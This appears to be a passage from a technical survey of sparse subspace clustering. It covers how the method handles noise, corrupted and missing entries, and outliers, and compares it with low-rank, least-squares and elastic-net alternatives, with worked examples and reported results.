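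With noise, the spans of two fragments are never exactly equal, so the noisy version of the algorithm needs the number of subspaces and a common dimension $d$ as inputs. It picks $d$ random points from each component that has at least $d$ points and computes their span. It measures the distance between two spans by $\sum_i \sin^2\theta^{(i)}$, where the $\theta^{(i)}$ are the principal angles between them, and merges the closest spans until the specified number of subspaces remains.

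The guarantee assumes a lower bound on the smallest singular value of every set of $d$ points from the same subspace. This assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the data set grows. Among 100 unit vectors in a plane, some two must span lines at most 1.8° apart, so the bound cannot exceed about 0.022. A small amount of noise can greatly change the span of such a pair.

The more serious weakness is sensitivity to false edges. Merging ignores edge weights, which avoids the problem of light true edges but means that even a light false edge can connect points from different subspaces. In the earlier example of two orthogonal planes with four points each, spectral clustering gave the right labels despite false edges of weight 0.1. Merging would fail there, because the eight points form a single component and the procedure never splits one. Li and colleagues call the approach unreliable in practice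 for this reason.

### Dense solutions under the affine constraint

In the test on two parallel lines, the program with weights that sum to one gave dense solutions for interior points. Li and colleagues prove that every interior point has such an optimal solution, with nonzero weights on all the other points in its affine subspace. One dense solution is enough to connect the whole subspace. The clustering is correct if the matrix is subspace-preserving and every subspace has at least one point with a dense solution.

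This remedy adds no penalty or threshold, but it depends on which solution the solver finds. Each interior point has both dense solutions and solutions with at most $d + 1$ nonzero weights, all with the same objective value. ADMM tends to find a dense one because the step that shrinks the weights has no effect when they are all non-negative.

The data must also contain interior points. Li and colleagues argue that there will be plenty, because the number of extreme points in Gaussian data grows only like $(\log N)^{(d-1)/2}$. But for $d = 10$ and $N = 1{,}000$ this expression is about 6,000, more than the number of points, so it gives no assurance at that size. If all points have the same length, as in the example of the two circles, none is a weighted average of the others, so there are no interior points and this result does not help.

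### Telling a fragment from a cluster

Without labels, the most direct test is to apply the earlier comparison of ranks to two clusters at a time. Two fragments of a four-dimensional subspace together still span four dimensions, while two independent four-dimensional subspaces span eight. A user can therefore deliberately ask for too many clusters and merge those that pass the test, which keeps spectral clustering's tolerance of low-weight false edges. The test works only when each cluster has clearly more points than its subspace has dimensions. Two groups of five points from the same 12-dimensional subspace would typically span 10 dimensions together and look like separate clusters.

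With noise, whether splitting the circles is an error depends on how small a variance counts as zero. Points near one of the two circles have a variance of 0.5 in two directions and 0.01 in the other two. If the noise variance is also about 0.01, two noisy planes describe the data about as well as one four-dimensional subspace, so the split may not be an error. A similar ambiguity arises when a mixture model of language-model activations splits one concept across several components.

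Agglomerative lossy compression, an older method that Elhamifar and Vidal describe, makes the choice of scale explicit. It merges groups as long as this reduces the number of bits needed to encode the points to within a chosen distortion. But the number of bits depends on how the points spread within a subspace as well as on the subspace itself. The method would probably keep the two circles apart even without noise, because two narrow distributions take fewer bits to encode than one broad one.

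## Noise, corrupted entries and outliers

The guarantees so far assume that every data point lies exactly in its subspace. Data from tracking points on moving objects in a video can violate this assumption. Each data point lists the positions of one tracked point over all frames. Small measurement errors in every frame add dense noise. If the tracker jumps to the wrong spot for a few frames, a few entries have large errors. A track that follows a reflection rather than an object is an outlier, a whole data point that belongs to no subspace. If something hides the tracked point in some frames, the entries for those frames are missing.

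### A program with two error terms

Elhamifar and Vidal build dense noise and large errors into the program itself. They write each observed point as

$$x_i = y_i + a_i + b_i,$$

where $y_i$ lies exactly in a subspace, $a_i$ has a few large nonzero entries and $b_i$ is noise of limited length. The clean points express each other, so $y_i = \sum_j c_{ji}\, y_j$. Substituting $y = x - a - b$ on both sides gives

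$$x_i = \sum_j c_{ji}\, x_j + e_i + z_i, \qquad e_i = a_i - \sum_j c_{ji}\, a_j, \qquad z_i = b_i - \sum_j c_{ji}\, b_j.$$

The error $e_i$ stays sparse only if the expression uses few points. Suppose each point has 2,000 entries, 20 of them badly wrong. If a point is expressed using nine others, $e_i$ has at most 200 nonzero entries, a tenth of the total. With 500 others, every entry of $e_i$ could be nonzero. The noise $z_i$ stays small if the weights are small, since its length is at most $(1 + \sum_j |c_{ji}|)$ times the length of the longest $b_j$.

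With the errors as columns of $E$ and $Z$, the program is

$$\min_{C, E, Z} \; \|C\|_1 + \lambda_e \|E\|_1 + \frac{\lambda_z}{2} \|Z\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = XC + E + Z, \;\; c_{ii} = 0,$$

where $\|Z\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $Z$. It is still convex. For data with noise but no large errors, one can drop $E$, and for data with only large errors, one can drop $Z$.

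The two penalties divide each error between $Z$ and $E$ according to its size. Let $r$ be the part of one entry that the other data points leave unexplained. If $|r|$ is at most $\lambda_e/\lambda_z$, minimizing the total penalty puts all of $r$ in $Z$. Otherwise, it puts a part of size $\lambda_e/\lambda_z$ in $Z$ and the rest in $E$. With a ratio of 0.1, an error of 0.05 goes entirely into $Z$, while an error of 0.8 is split into 0.1 in $Z$ and 0.7 in $E$. The penalty on a large error therefore grows linearly rather than quadratically with its size, so a few bad entries have less influence on the weights.

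### How large the penalties must be

If errors are too cheap, the program treats a whole point as error and gives it no weights at all. For the program without $E$, we can find the exact limit. Start from zero weights and put a tiny weight $\epsilon$ on point $j$. This adds $\epsilon$ to the $\ell_1$ norm and lowers the squared term by about $\lambda_z\,\epsilon\,|x_i^\top x_j|$. The change pays off only if $\lambda_z |x_i^\top x_j| > 1$ for some $j$, so every point gets a nonzero expression exactly when

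$$\lambda_z > \frac{1}{\mu_z}, \qquad \mu_z = \min_i \max_{j \neq i} |x_i^\top x_j|.$$

Elhamifar and Vidal set $\lambda_z = \alpha_z/\mu_z$ with $\alpha_z > 1$. For the program without $Z$, they use $\lambda_e = \alpha_e/\mu_e$ with $\alpha_e > 1$, where $\mu_e = \min_i \max_{j \neq i} \|x_j\|_1$. If $\lambda_e \leq 1/\mu_e$, at least one point has an optimal solution with all weights zero, because any combination of the other points adds at least as much to the penalty on the weights as it removes from the error term. Exceeding this limit does not guarantee nonzero weights.

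The rule for $\lambda_z$ is sensitive to isolated points. If every unit vector in the data has an inner product of at least 0.9 with some other point, any $\lambda_z$ above about 1.1 satisfies it. A single outlier whose largest inner product with another point is 0.1 raises the minimum to 10 for the whole data set, which forces a much closer fit to the other, noisy points. Setting $\lambda_z$ separately for each point avoids this.

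### Noise in the dictionary

Without $E$, the program is the lasso, a standard method of sparse regression. The usual theory of the lasso assumes that only the target is noisy and that there is one true set of weights to recover. In subspace clustering, the points that express the target are noisy too, and many sets of weights are equally good. The usual theory also requires the columns of the dictionary to be sufficiently different from each other. Wang and Xu (2013) point out in *Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering* that two identical data points are enough to violate this. They count the program as successful if the weights of every point are subspace-preserving and not all zero.

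Allowing some error can help even with clean data. Suppose a plane contains unit vectors at 10°, 0° and −10° to the $x$-axis, and the data also include the points $(0, 0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0, 0.71, -0.71)$ from two lines outside the plane. The exact program expresses the vector at 10° with a weight of 0.98 on the vector at 0° and 0.12 on each of the two outside points, which supply the small remainder while adding little to the $\ell_1$ norm. The lasso with $\lambda_z = 5$ leaves that remainder as error and puts a weight of 0.78 on the vector at 0° and none on any other point, so the false links disappear.

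### A penalty that depends on the dimension

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues argue that $\lambda_z$ should be about $\sqrt d$ for a point from a $d$-dimensional subspace. (They put the penalty on the weights instead, so their $\lambda$ is $1/\lambda_z$.) Random unit vectors in such a subspace have inner products of at most about $\sqrt{\log N / d}$, so a $\lambda_z$ far below $\sqrt d$ gives no links. A $\lambda_z$ far above $\sqrt d$ forces a nearly exact fit, which the program may achieve by using points from other subspaces. In simulations with a single subspace, setting $\lambda_z = \sqrt d$ linked each point to about $d/2$ others, and doubling $\lambda_z$ raised this to about $3d/4$.

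Since $d$ is unknown, they estimate it separately for each point:

1. Minimise $\sum_j |c_{ji}|$ while keeping the length of the error $x_i - Xc_i$ below $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the length of the noise relative to the signal.
2. Multiply the resulting sum by 4 and use the product as $\lambda_z$ in the lasso.

The factor of 4 comes from simulations in which the sum was close to $\sqrt d/4$. The method adapts to the dimension but still requires the user to know $\sigma$. It is most useful when the dimensions differ widely. If all subspaces have the same known dimension, as in motion segmentation, the user can set $\lambda_z = \sqrt d$.

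The heuristic was tested on 22 random subspaces with dimensions from 10 to 200 in a 2,000-dimensional space, with five points per dimension and $\sigma = 0.3$. With $\lambda_z = \sqrt d$, there were no false links and about $d/2$ correct ones per point, even though the subspace dimensions sum to 2,200.

Their theorem covers random points on fixed subspaces. With high probability, a point has no false links if $\sigma$ is below a fixed constant, the sampling density is above another, and the normalised affinity between its subspace and every other is at most $\kappa_0/\log N$ for a third constant $\kappa_0$. The dimensions must also be below a constant times $D/(\log N)^2$. With a suitable upper limit on $\lambda_z$'s inverse, each point also has at least a constant times $d/\log\rho$ correct links, where $\rho$ is the sampling density. For larger noise, the limit on affinity becomes

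$$\frac{\kappa_0}{\log N} - \sigma \sqrt{\frac{d}{2 D \log N}}.$$

The subtracted term is small when $d$ is much smaller than $D$, because most random noise falls outside any given subspace. In 1,000 dimensions, a random noise vector as long as the signal has a component only about a tenth that long within a 10-dimensional subspace.

### Arbitrary noise and random noise

Wang and Xu also allow noise that an adversary has chosen to do the most harm. Their condition uses the inradius $r$ and a version of the subspace incoherence $\mu$ that they compute from noisy points. If all subspaces have the same $r$ and $\mu$, and the clean points have unit length, a suitable $\lambda_z$ exists whenever the length $\delta$ of the noise satisfies

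$$\delta \le \frac{r(r - \mu)}{2 + 7r}.$$

With $\delta = 0$, this reduces to the noiseless condition $\mu < r$. For six evenly spaced points in a plane, $r$ is 0.87, so if $\mu$ is 0.5, the theorem allows noise of up to about 4% of the signal's length. Since $r$ is at most 1, the limit cannot exceed 1/9, or about 11%.

These limits are low, but the theorem requires no assumption about how the points or the noise are distributed. It therefore covers data that only roughly fit a union of subspaces. If the variance within a group falls off gradually over many directions, one can count the weaker directions as noise. The guarantee holds if any such split satisfies the condition, and the user does not have to find it. However, the suitable range of $\lambda_z$ depends on $r$, $\mu$ and $\delta$, which the user does not know. Wang and Xu suggest starting near $1/\mu_z$, or varying $\lambda_z$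 for each point until that point has a chosen number of nonzero weights.

Random noise does much less harm. Wang and Xu compare how much of it each analysis tolerates, apart from constants and logarithms, with $a$ as the normalised affinity:

| Setting | Wang and Xu | Soltanolkotabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary noise, any points | $r(r-\mu)$ | no result |
| Random noise, random points on fixed subspaces | $\dfrac{D^{1/4}}{\sqrt d}\,(1-a)$ | $1-a$ |
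| Random noise, random subspaces and points | $\dfrac{D^{1/4}}{\sqrt d}\left(1-\sqrt{d/D}\right)$ | $1-\sqrt{d/D}$ |

Wang and Xu's bound is therefore better when $d$ is below about $\sqrt D$ and worse above it. In 10,000 dimensions, the factor $D^{1/4}/\sqrt d$ is 5 for subspaces of dimension 4 but 0.5 for subspaces of dimension 400. When $d$ is small and $D$ is large enough, the bound allows noise larger than the signal.

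"Large enough" is far beyond most data sets. For random subspaces, the theorem requires

$$\sigma(1 + \sigma) < \frac{c(\rho)^2 \log\rho}{20} \cdot \frac{\sqrt D}{d}.$$

If the subspaces have dimension 10 with 20 points per dimension, and $c(\rho)$ equals $1/\sqrt8$, its value for dense samples, the theorem allows noise of about 16% of the signal's length in an ambient space of 10,000 dimensions. Allowing noise equal in length to the signal would require more than a million ambient dimensions.

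The algorithm works under harder conditions than its guarantees cover, as it does without noise. Soltanolkotabi and Candès generated ten 20-dimensional subspaces in only 50 dimensions and added noise up to 40% of the signal's length. The largest gap between eigenvalues shrank as the noise grew, but it still gave the correct number of subspaces at every noise level. However, the points were random, which is a favourable case. Wang and Xu object that uniformly distributed points poorly model real motions and faces, whose variance is concentrated in a few directions of each subspace.

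Neither analysis includes the term $E$, so large errors in a few entries are covered only if their total length is within Wang and Xu's limit for arbitrary noise. Both analyses also cover only the choice of points, not the final labels. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues expect the many correct links to connect the points in each subspace, but do not prove it. Wang and colleagues obtain correct final labels under small arbitrary noise by merging fragments with similar spans.

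### Finding outliers by the cost of expressing them

A point in a $d$-dimensional subspace typically has an expression with an $\ell_1$ norm of at most about $\sqrt d$. A random point in the whole space needs about $\sqrt D$. Soltanolkotabi and Candès therefore solve the exact program for every point, remove the points whose norm exceeds a threshold, and cluster the rest. With $\gamma = (N-1)/D$, their threshold is

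$$T = \begin{cases} \sqrt{D} \cdot \sqrt{\dfrac{2}{\pi\gamma}}, & 1 \le \gamma \le e, \\[2ex] \sqrt{D} \cdot \sqrt{\dfrac{2}{\pi e \log\gamma}}, & \gamma \ge e. \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ falls as $\gamma$ grows, because with more points in the same space, even an outlier has others nearby that can express it. The proof covers only a threshold lower than $T$ by a factor of at least $\sqrt e \approx 1.65$, but $T$ itself is conjectured to work.

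In their simulations, subspaces of dimension 5 contained $10D$ points in total, and another $10D$ points were outliers. For $D = 50$, $T$ is 2.0, and the test found every outlier but also flagged a few inliers. For $D = 100$, $T$ is 2.8, and the test made no mistakes, while the lower threshold from the proof performed poorly. For $D = 200$, the test made no mistakes with either threshold.

The theorem on outliers that are uniformly random on the unit sphere allows a surprisingly large number of them. If $N_d$ is the number of real points, the test finds all the outliers with high probability as long as there are fewer than

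$$\frac{1}{D}\, e^{c\sqrt D} - N_d,$$

where $c$ is a constant. This holds for any arrangement of the subspaces. To avoid flagging real points as well, which the theorem guarantees only if they are random within their subspaces, the number of outliers must also be below

$$D\,\rho^{\,c_2 D/d} - N_d, \qquad c_2 = \frac{c(\rho)^2}{2e^2\pi}.$$

Both limits grow exponentially, but $c_2$ is only about 0.003 even for dense samples. In the simulation with $D = 100$, the first term of the second limit is about 109 and $N_d$ is 1,000. The theorem therefore allows no outliers, although the test handled 1,000 of them.

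Coefficients with a large ℓ1 norm do not always indicate an outlier. In the earlier example, representing a point perpendicular to a narrow cluster in its own plane took coefficients with an ℓ1 norm of 5.76, well above these thresholds, using only points in that plane. The test would also keep two nearly identical outliers, because each can represent the other with a coefficient of about 1. The theorem assumes that the inliers lie exactly in their subspaces, so it does not cover noisy data.

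### Finding outliers by random walks

The cost test uses only the size of the weights. You, Robinson and Vidal (2017), in *Provable Self-Representation Based Outlier Detection in a Union of Subspaces*, also use the direction of the links. Real points generally express themselves through other real points, while outliers use both real points and outliers. A walk that moves from each point to one of the points in its expression will therefore tend to end among the real points and stay there. The method has four steps:

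1. Express every point with an elastic net, whose squared penalty creates more links.
2. Let a walk move from point $i$ to point $j$ with probability $|c_{ji}| / \sum_k |c_{ki}|$.
3. Start with equal probability at every point, take $T$ steps, and average the probability of being at each point over all the steps. You and colleagues use $T = 1{,}000$.
4. Flag the points whose average is below a threshold.

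Suppose 60% of the outliers' weight is on real points and 40% is on other outliers. A walk that starts at an outlier then has about a 1% chance of still being among the outliers after five steps.

The averaging in step 3 is necessary because a walk can alternate between two sets of points forever. In the earlier example with four points in a plane, $p_1$ and $p_3$ use only $p_2$ and $p_4$, and vice versa. A walk from $p_1$ is therefore at $p_2$ or $p_4$ after every odd number of steps and at $p_1$ or $p_3$ after every even number, so the probabilities at single steps never converge, but their average does.

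Chong You and colleagues prove that the method identifies every outlier, in the limit of infinitely many steps and with a threshold of zero, under three conditions. First, the expressions of real points must be subspace-preserving. Second, within each subspace, the links must provide a path from every point to every other in both directions, which is stricter than the connectivity that clustering needs. Without such paths, a real point that no other point uses would look like an outlier, because no walk would return to it. Third, every subset of the outliers must have a link to some point outside that subset. If two outliers use only each other, a walk that reaches them never leaves, and the method classifies them as real points. Near-duplicate outliers can make this test fail, as they can the cost test, but here a single link to another point may be enough to prevent it.

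They compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen outlier as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real point. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Real points | Cost test | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| One person's face | 0.844 | 0.986 |
| Three people's faces | 0.848 | 0.985 |
| One Caltech-256 category | 0.772 | 0.948 |
| Five Caltech-256 categories | 0.774 | 0.913 |
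| One Coil-100 object | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| Seven Coil-100 objects | 0.991 | 0.996 |

The faces are from Extended Yale B, a collection of photographs of 38 people under 64 lighting conditions. Coil-100 contains photographs of objects from many angles, and the Caltech-256 points are features that a neural network computed from photographs. Outliers made up half of the data in both Caltech tests and in the test with one Coil object, and 15% in the test with three faces and the test with seven objects. For the test with one face, You and colleagues report 25% in one place and 35% in another.

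Outlier Pursuit, a method that fits one low-dimensional subspace to all the inliers, did nearly as well on faces, with an AUC of 0.972 for one person and 0.968 for three. On five Caltech categories its AUC dropped to 0.629, perhaps because several categories together fill too many dimensions for a single subspace. You and colleagues suspect that the data may also lie on curved surfaces.

Both tests would probably perform worse in practice than the table suggests. You et al. tuned the penalty to each data set, which a user without labels could not do in the same way. In the face and Coil experiments, they also took at most one outlier from each remaining person or object, so the data never included two outlying pictures of the same face, the hardest case for either method.

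### Missing entries

Unlike large errors, missing entries have known positions. Elhamifar and Vidal suggest filling a small number of gaps with random values and letting $E$ absorb the resulting errors, but they note that this does not use the known positions.

Their alternative is to keep only the coordinates that every point has and run the algorithm on those. This works well if the gaps coincide, as when something blocks the camera for a few frames, but it fails quickly if they are scattered. Suppose each entry of 1,000-dimensional data is missing independently with a probability of 1%. With 100 points, about 366 coordinates remain complete, but with 1,000 points there are usually none. Dropping coordinates can also bring subspaces closer together, since two subspaces may differ mainly in the dropped coordinates.

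Filling the gaps with zeros keeps all the coordinates, and the error in each point is then the missing part of the vector. For a unit vector spread evenly over its coordinates, losing a share $p$ of the entries gives an error of length $\sqrt p$, which is 0.1 for 1% and 0.32 for 10%. Wang and Xu's limit of 1/9 for arbitrary noise therefore covers at most about 1.2% missing entries. Their theorems for random noise tolerate more, but do not apply here because the error depends on the point itself. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Subspace Clustering with Missing Entries* (2018) extends the argument from dual directions to incomplete points. It also proves a new bound for arbitrary noise, but reports that adapting the penalty to the data still gives a better one, in which the tolerable noise variance no longer depends on $d$.

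A simpler algorithm has a much stronger guarantee. In *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding*, Heckel and Bölcskei (2013) link each point to the points at the smallest angles to it and then apply spectral clustering. They prove that this succeeds even when the number of missing entries per point grows in proportion to $D$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Angles can still identify neighbours after such losses if the missing entries are set to zero. If each entry is missing independently with probability $p$, a coordinate contributes to the inner product of two points only when both have it, so every inner product is multiplied by $(1-p)^2$ on average. With 30% missing, that factor is 0.49, but the order of the neighbours stays roughly the same if the points have many coordinates of similar size.

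The same method tolerates noise, but less of it as the affinity between subspaces rises. According to Wang and colleagues, its guarantee under random noise covers the final clusters, unlike those from the two lasso analyses, but requires the points within each subspace to be random.

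## Low-rank and least-squares alternatives to sparsity

The $\ell_1$ penalty can link each point to so few others that a subspace breaks into several clusters. Several rival methods keep self-expression and spectral clustering but change the penalty. Li and colleagues write them all in one form,

$$\min_{C,E} \; \Omega(C) + \lambda\,\Phi(E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = XC + E,$$

with or without a zero diagonal. The penalty $\Omega$ largely decides how dense the similarity graph is. Sparse subspace clustering penalises the absolute weights, which leaves few edges. Least-squares regression penalises the squared weights, and low-rank representation penalises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $C$. Both give dense graphs. The elastic net mixes absolute and squared weights, so the user can choose a density in between. The error penalty $\Phi$ depends on the kind of error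 the user expects.

### Low-rank representation

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Recovery of Subspace Structures by Low-Rank Representation*, look for the coefficient matrix of lowest rank. Minimising the rank is NP-hard and can have many solutions, so they minimise the nuclear norm instead. For noise-free data the program is

$$\min_C \; \|C\|_* \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = XC.$$

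If $X$ has rank $r$ and singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $V$ has $r$ columns, the unique solution is

$$C = VV^\top.$$

No other feasible matrix has a smaller nuclear norm than $VV^\top$. Multiplying $X = XC$ on the left by $\Sigma^{-1}U^\top$ gives $V^\top = V^\top C$, and hence $VV^\top C = VV^\top$. Projecting $C$ cannot increase its nuclear norm, so $\|C\|_*$ is at least $\|VV^\top\|_* = r$. The identity matrix also satisfies $X = XC$, but its nuclear norm is $N$, so the program does not need a zero-diagonal constraint.

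An older factorization method for separating moving objects already used $VV^\top$, under the name "shape interaction matrix". *Analysis and Improvement of Low Rank Representation for Subspace segmentation* (Wei and Lin, 2011) therefore concludes that low-rank representation is essentially a factorization method. Any advantage over the older method must come from how it handles errors.

For independent subspaces, $VV^\top$ is subspace-preserving no matter how small the angles between the subspaces are. It depends only on the row space of $X$, which doesn't change when we apply an invertible linear map to all the points. We can choose a map that makes the subspaces orthogonal, so the entries of $VV^\top$ for pairs of points from different subspaces are zero.

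Independence is also necessary for $VV^\top$ to be block-diagonal with one block per subspace. If it has this form, each block has to reproduce points that span $d_\ell$ dimensions, so its rank is at least $d_\ell$. The ranks of the blocks add up to $r$, the dimension of the joint span, so the subspace dimensions add up to at most $r$ and the subspaces are independent.

Three lines in a plane violate this condition. If the lines are at 0°, 60° and 120°, and each contains a unit vector and its opposite, the entries of $VV^\top$ are $1/3$ in absolute value for points on the same line and $1/6$ for points on different lines. Each point shares its line with one other point, and the remaining four are on different lines, so two thirds of the weight between it and other points connects it to the wrong lines. The $\ell_1$ program links each point only to its opposite.

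Spectral clustering can still label these six points correctly because the true links are heavier. Liu and colleagues report a similar result for eleven disjoint 20-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space, where $VV^\top$ was close to block-diagonal. The subspace dimensions sum to 220, only 10% more than the dimension of the space.

### Outliers and noise in low-rank methods

For data with outliers, Liu and colleagues penalise the sum of the lengths of the columns of $E$. Their solver repeatedly shortens every column by a fixed amount and sets columns shorter than that amount to zero, so $E$ tends to be nonzero for only a few points. They state that the method identifies every outlier and recovers the clean row space if the outliers are independent of the subspaces and make up less than some limiting fraction of the data. The $\lambda$ in their theorem depends on that limit, which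 the user does not know. In a simulation with 200 points from five subspaces and 50 large outliers, any $\lambda$ from 0.16 to 0.34 worked.

Their guarantee for data that also contain noise is too loose to be useful in practice. It bounds the distance between $C$ and the clean $VV^\top$ by $\min(D, N) + r$, where $r$ is the rank of the clean data. In their simulation this bound is 540, but the Frobenius norm of $VV^\top$ (the root of the sum of its squared entries) is only 6.3, so even $C = 0$ satisfies the bound. The actual result was much better, with a relative error of 0.17, compared with 0.66 for PCA.

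Using the noisy data to express themselves is another weakness. *Robust Shape Interaction*, Wei and Lin's variant, and low-rank subspace clustering (LRSC) both use a denoised copy of the data instead, as *Relations among Some Low Rank Subspace Recovery Models* (2014) points out. With squared errors, the program becomes

$$\min_{A,C} \; \|C\|_* + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|X - A\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A = AC.$$

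For any clean matrix $A$, the smallest possible $\|C\|_*$ is the rank of $A$. Keeping a singular value $\sigma$ of the data therefore adds 1 to the objective, and dropping it adds $\lambda\sigma^2/2$. The solution keeps the singular values above $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$ and forms $VV^\top$ from their right singular vectors, which amounts to running PCA and then computing the shape interaction matrix.

### Least-squares regression

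Lu, Min and colleagues (2014), in *Robust and Efficient Subspace Segmentation via Least Squares Regression*, minimise $\|X - XC\|_F^2 + \eta\|C\|_F^2$, which is ridge regression of the data on themselves. The solution needs one matrix inverse:

$$C = (X^\top X + \eta I)^{-1} X^\top X.$$

With a zero diagonal, the solution is $c_{ji} = -G_{ji}/G_{ii}$ for $j \neq i$, where $G = (X^\top X + \eta I)^{-1}$.

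As $\eta$ goes to zero, the solution of least-squares regression without the zero-diagonal constraint approaches $VV^\top$, which is also the solution of low-rank representation on noise-free data. The same argument about ranks therefore shows that both methods need independent subspaces. *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2015) notes that these penalties have closed-form solutions that are quick to compute, but guarantee correct links only when the subspaces are independent and the data are clean.

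Lu and colleagues find a general condition that explains why so many penalties work for independent subspaces. Suppose that $f(C)$ has these properties:

1. Reordering the points does not change $f$.
2. Setting the blocks between two groups of points to zero never increases $f$, and lowers it if any entry in those blocks was nonzero.
3. For a block-diagonal matrix, $f$ is the sum of its values on the blocks.

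If the points span their subspaces well enough for $X = XC$ to have a solution under the chosen constraints, properties 1 and 2 make every optimal $C$ block-diagonal. By property 3, each block solves the same problem for its own subspace. The proof deletes all links between subspaces, as in the earlier argument for the $\ell_1$ norm. The $\ell_1$ norm, the nuclear norm, the sum of squares and positive combinations of them all satisfy the condition.

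The rank itself violates property 2. Take the points $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,2)$ on two perpendicular lines. One coefficient matrix of minimum rank expresses the first point as

$$(1,0) = 0.5\,(1,0) + 0.25\,(2,0) + (0,1) - 0.5\,(0,2).$$

The last two terms cancel, but they link the point to the wrong line. Deleting these terms and the other false links leaves the rank at 2, so minimising rank does not favour the correct matrix. Lu and colleagues infer that low rank does not explain why low-rank representation succeeds.

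They prefer the squared penalty because of its grouping effect: points that are highly correlated get similar weights. If $y$ and the data points have unit length, and the expression of $y$ gives points $i$ and $j$ the weights $c_i$ and $c_j$, then

$$|c_i - c_j| \le \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{2\,(1 - x_i^\top x_j)}.$$

Two copies of a point therefore get equal weights, which avoids the isolated pairs that near-duplicates can cause in sparse subspace clustering. The bound is weak for other points. With $\eta = 0.0048$, the value Lu and colleagues used for motion segmentation, the bound allows the weights of two points with a correlation of 0.99 to differ by up to 29.

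### Two lines at a small angle

The grouping effect ignores which subspace a point belongs to, and this can matter even when the subspaces are independent. Take two lines 10° apart, each with a unit vector and its opposite. With an exact fit, all the penalties above give no false links. If the programs allow squared errors, low-rank representation, LRSC and least-squares regression all return a matrix of the form $V f(\Sigma) V^\top$, and differ only in how they treat each singular value:

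| Method | $f(\sigma)$ |
|---|---|
| Low-rank representation | $\max\left(0,\, 1 - 1/(\lambda\sigma^2)\right)$ |
| LRSC | 1 if $\sigma > \sqrt{2/\lambda}$, otherwise 0 |
| Least-squares regression | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \eta)$ |

The squared singular values of the four points are 3.97 and 0.03. The smaller value corresponds to the direction that separates the lines, and all three methods tend to suppress that direction as noise. With $\eta = 0.1$, least-squares regression gives weights of 0.30 within a line and 0.19 between lines. Low-rank representation drops the direction completely when $\lambda$ is below 33, and LRSC does so below 66. Every pair of points then gets the same weight, 0.25, so the graph contains no information about the lines.

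The lasso still links each point only to the opposite point on the same line. Its residual lies along that line, and points on the other line never correlate with the residual strongly enough to get nonzero coefficients.

### The elastic net

You, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering*, combine the absolute and squared penalties. For each point they solve

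$$\min_{c_i} \; \lambda\|c_i\|_1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\|c_i\|_2^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|x_i - Xc_i\|_2^2, \qquad c_{ii} = 0.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives sparse subspace clustering, and $\lambda = 0$ gives least-squares regression with a zero diagonal. The four points in a plane from the algorithm section, $p_1 = (1,0)$, $p_2 = (0,1)$, $p_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $p_4 = (0.8, 0.6)$, show the difference. With an exact fit, the weights that express $p_3$ are:

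| Penalty | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Elastic net, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Squared weights, zero diagonal | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The elastic net uses all three other points when $\lambda$ is below 0.57 and only $p_2$ and $p_4$ above that. If we add a copy of the four points in an orthogonal plane, every method gives the copies zero weight.

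You and colleagues explain geometrically which points get a nonzero weight. They define the oracle point as the scaled error of the optimal solution,

$$\delta = \gamma\,(x_i - Xc_i).$$

For $\lambda < 1$, point $j$ has a nonzero weight exactly when $|x_j^\top\delta| > \lambda$. For unit-length points, this means $x_j$ or $-x_j$ lies within an angle of $\arccos(\lambda/\|\delta\|)$ of the oracle point. The two caps of the sphere that satisfy this condition form the oracle region. In the exact-fit limit for $p_3$, the angle is 55° at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 38° at $\lambda = 0.8$. The direction of $p_1$ is inside the region at $\lambda = 0.5$ but outside it at $\lambda = 0.8$.

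To test for false links, compute the oracle region for $x_i$ using only the other points in its own subspace. The full solution is subspace-preserving if and only if no point from another subspace falls inside that region. A larger region gives more links within the subspace but also leaves more room for false ones. You and colleagues prove that there are none if the cosine of the angle between $\delta$ and every outside point is at most

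$$\frac{r^2}{r + (1-\lambda)/\lambda},$$

where $r$ is the inradius of the points in the subspace without $x_i$. For $r = 0.87$, as with six evenly spaced points in a plane after removing one, the required angle rises from 30° as $\lambda$ approaches 1 to 40° at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 66° at $\lambda = 0.5$. They also prove a weaker condition that replaces $r$ with the cosine of the angle between $\delta$ and the nearest point in the subspace. It requires good coverage only near the oracle point, and one can compute it when the labels are known.

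Even a small squared term can create false links between close subspaces. If the data points on a line are a unit vector and its opposite, the oracle point has length about 1 when $\gamma$ is large. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the oracle region extends about 18° from the line, so the elastic net links two lines 10° apart. The weights of these links shrink as $\gamma$ grows.

### A solver based on the oracle region

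Points outside the oracle region have no effect on the solution, so a solver can ignore most of the data. You and colleagues' solver, ORGEN, works as follows for each point:

1. Start with a small active set, such as the points with the largest weights in the least-squares solution.
2. Solve the elastic net using only the active set, and compute the oracle point.
3. Replace the active set with all the data points in the new oracle region.
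4. Stop if this adds no new points. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The objective falls in every round that adds a point, so no active set repeats and the algorithm reaches the optimum after finitely many rounds. To limit memory, the algorithm can add only the few points that correlate best with $\delta$. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, clustering took 28 minutes with at most two rounds per point. Sparse subspace clustering with another active-set solver took 1,350 minutes.

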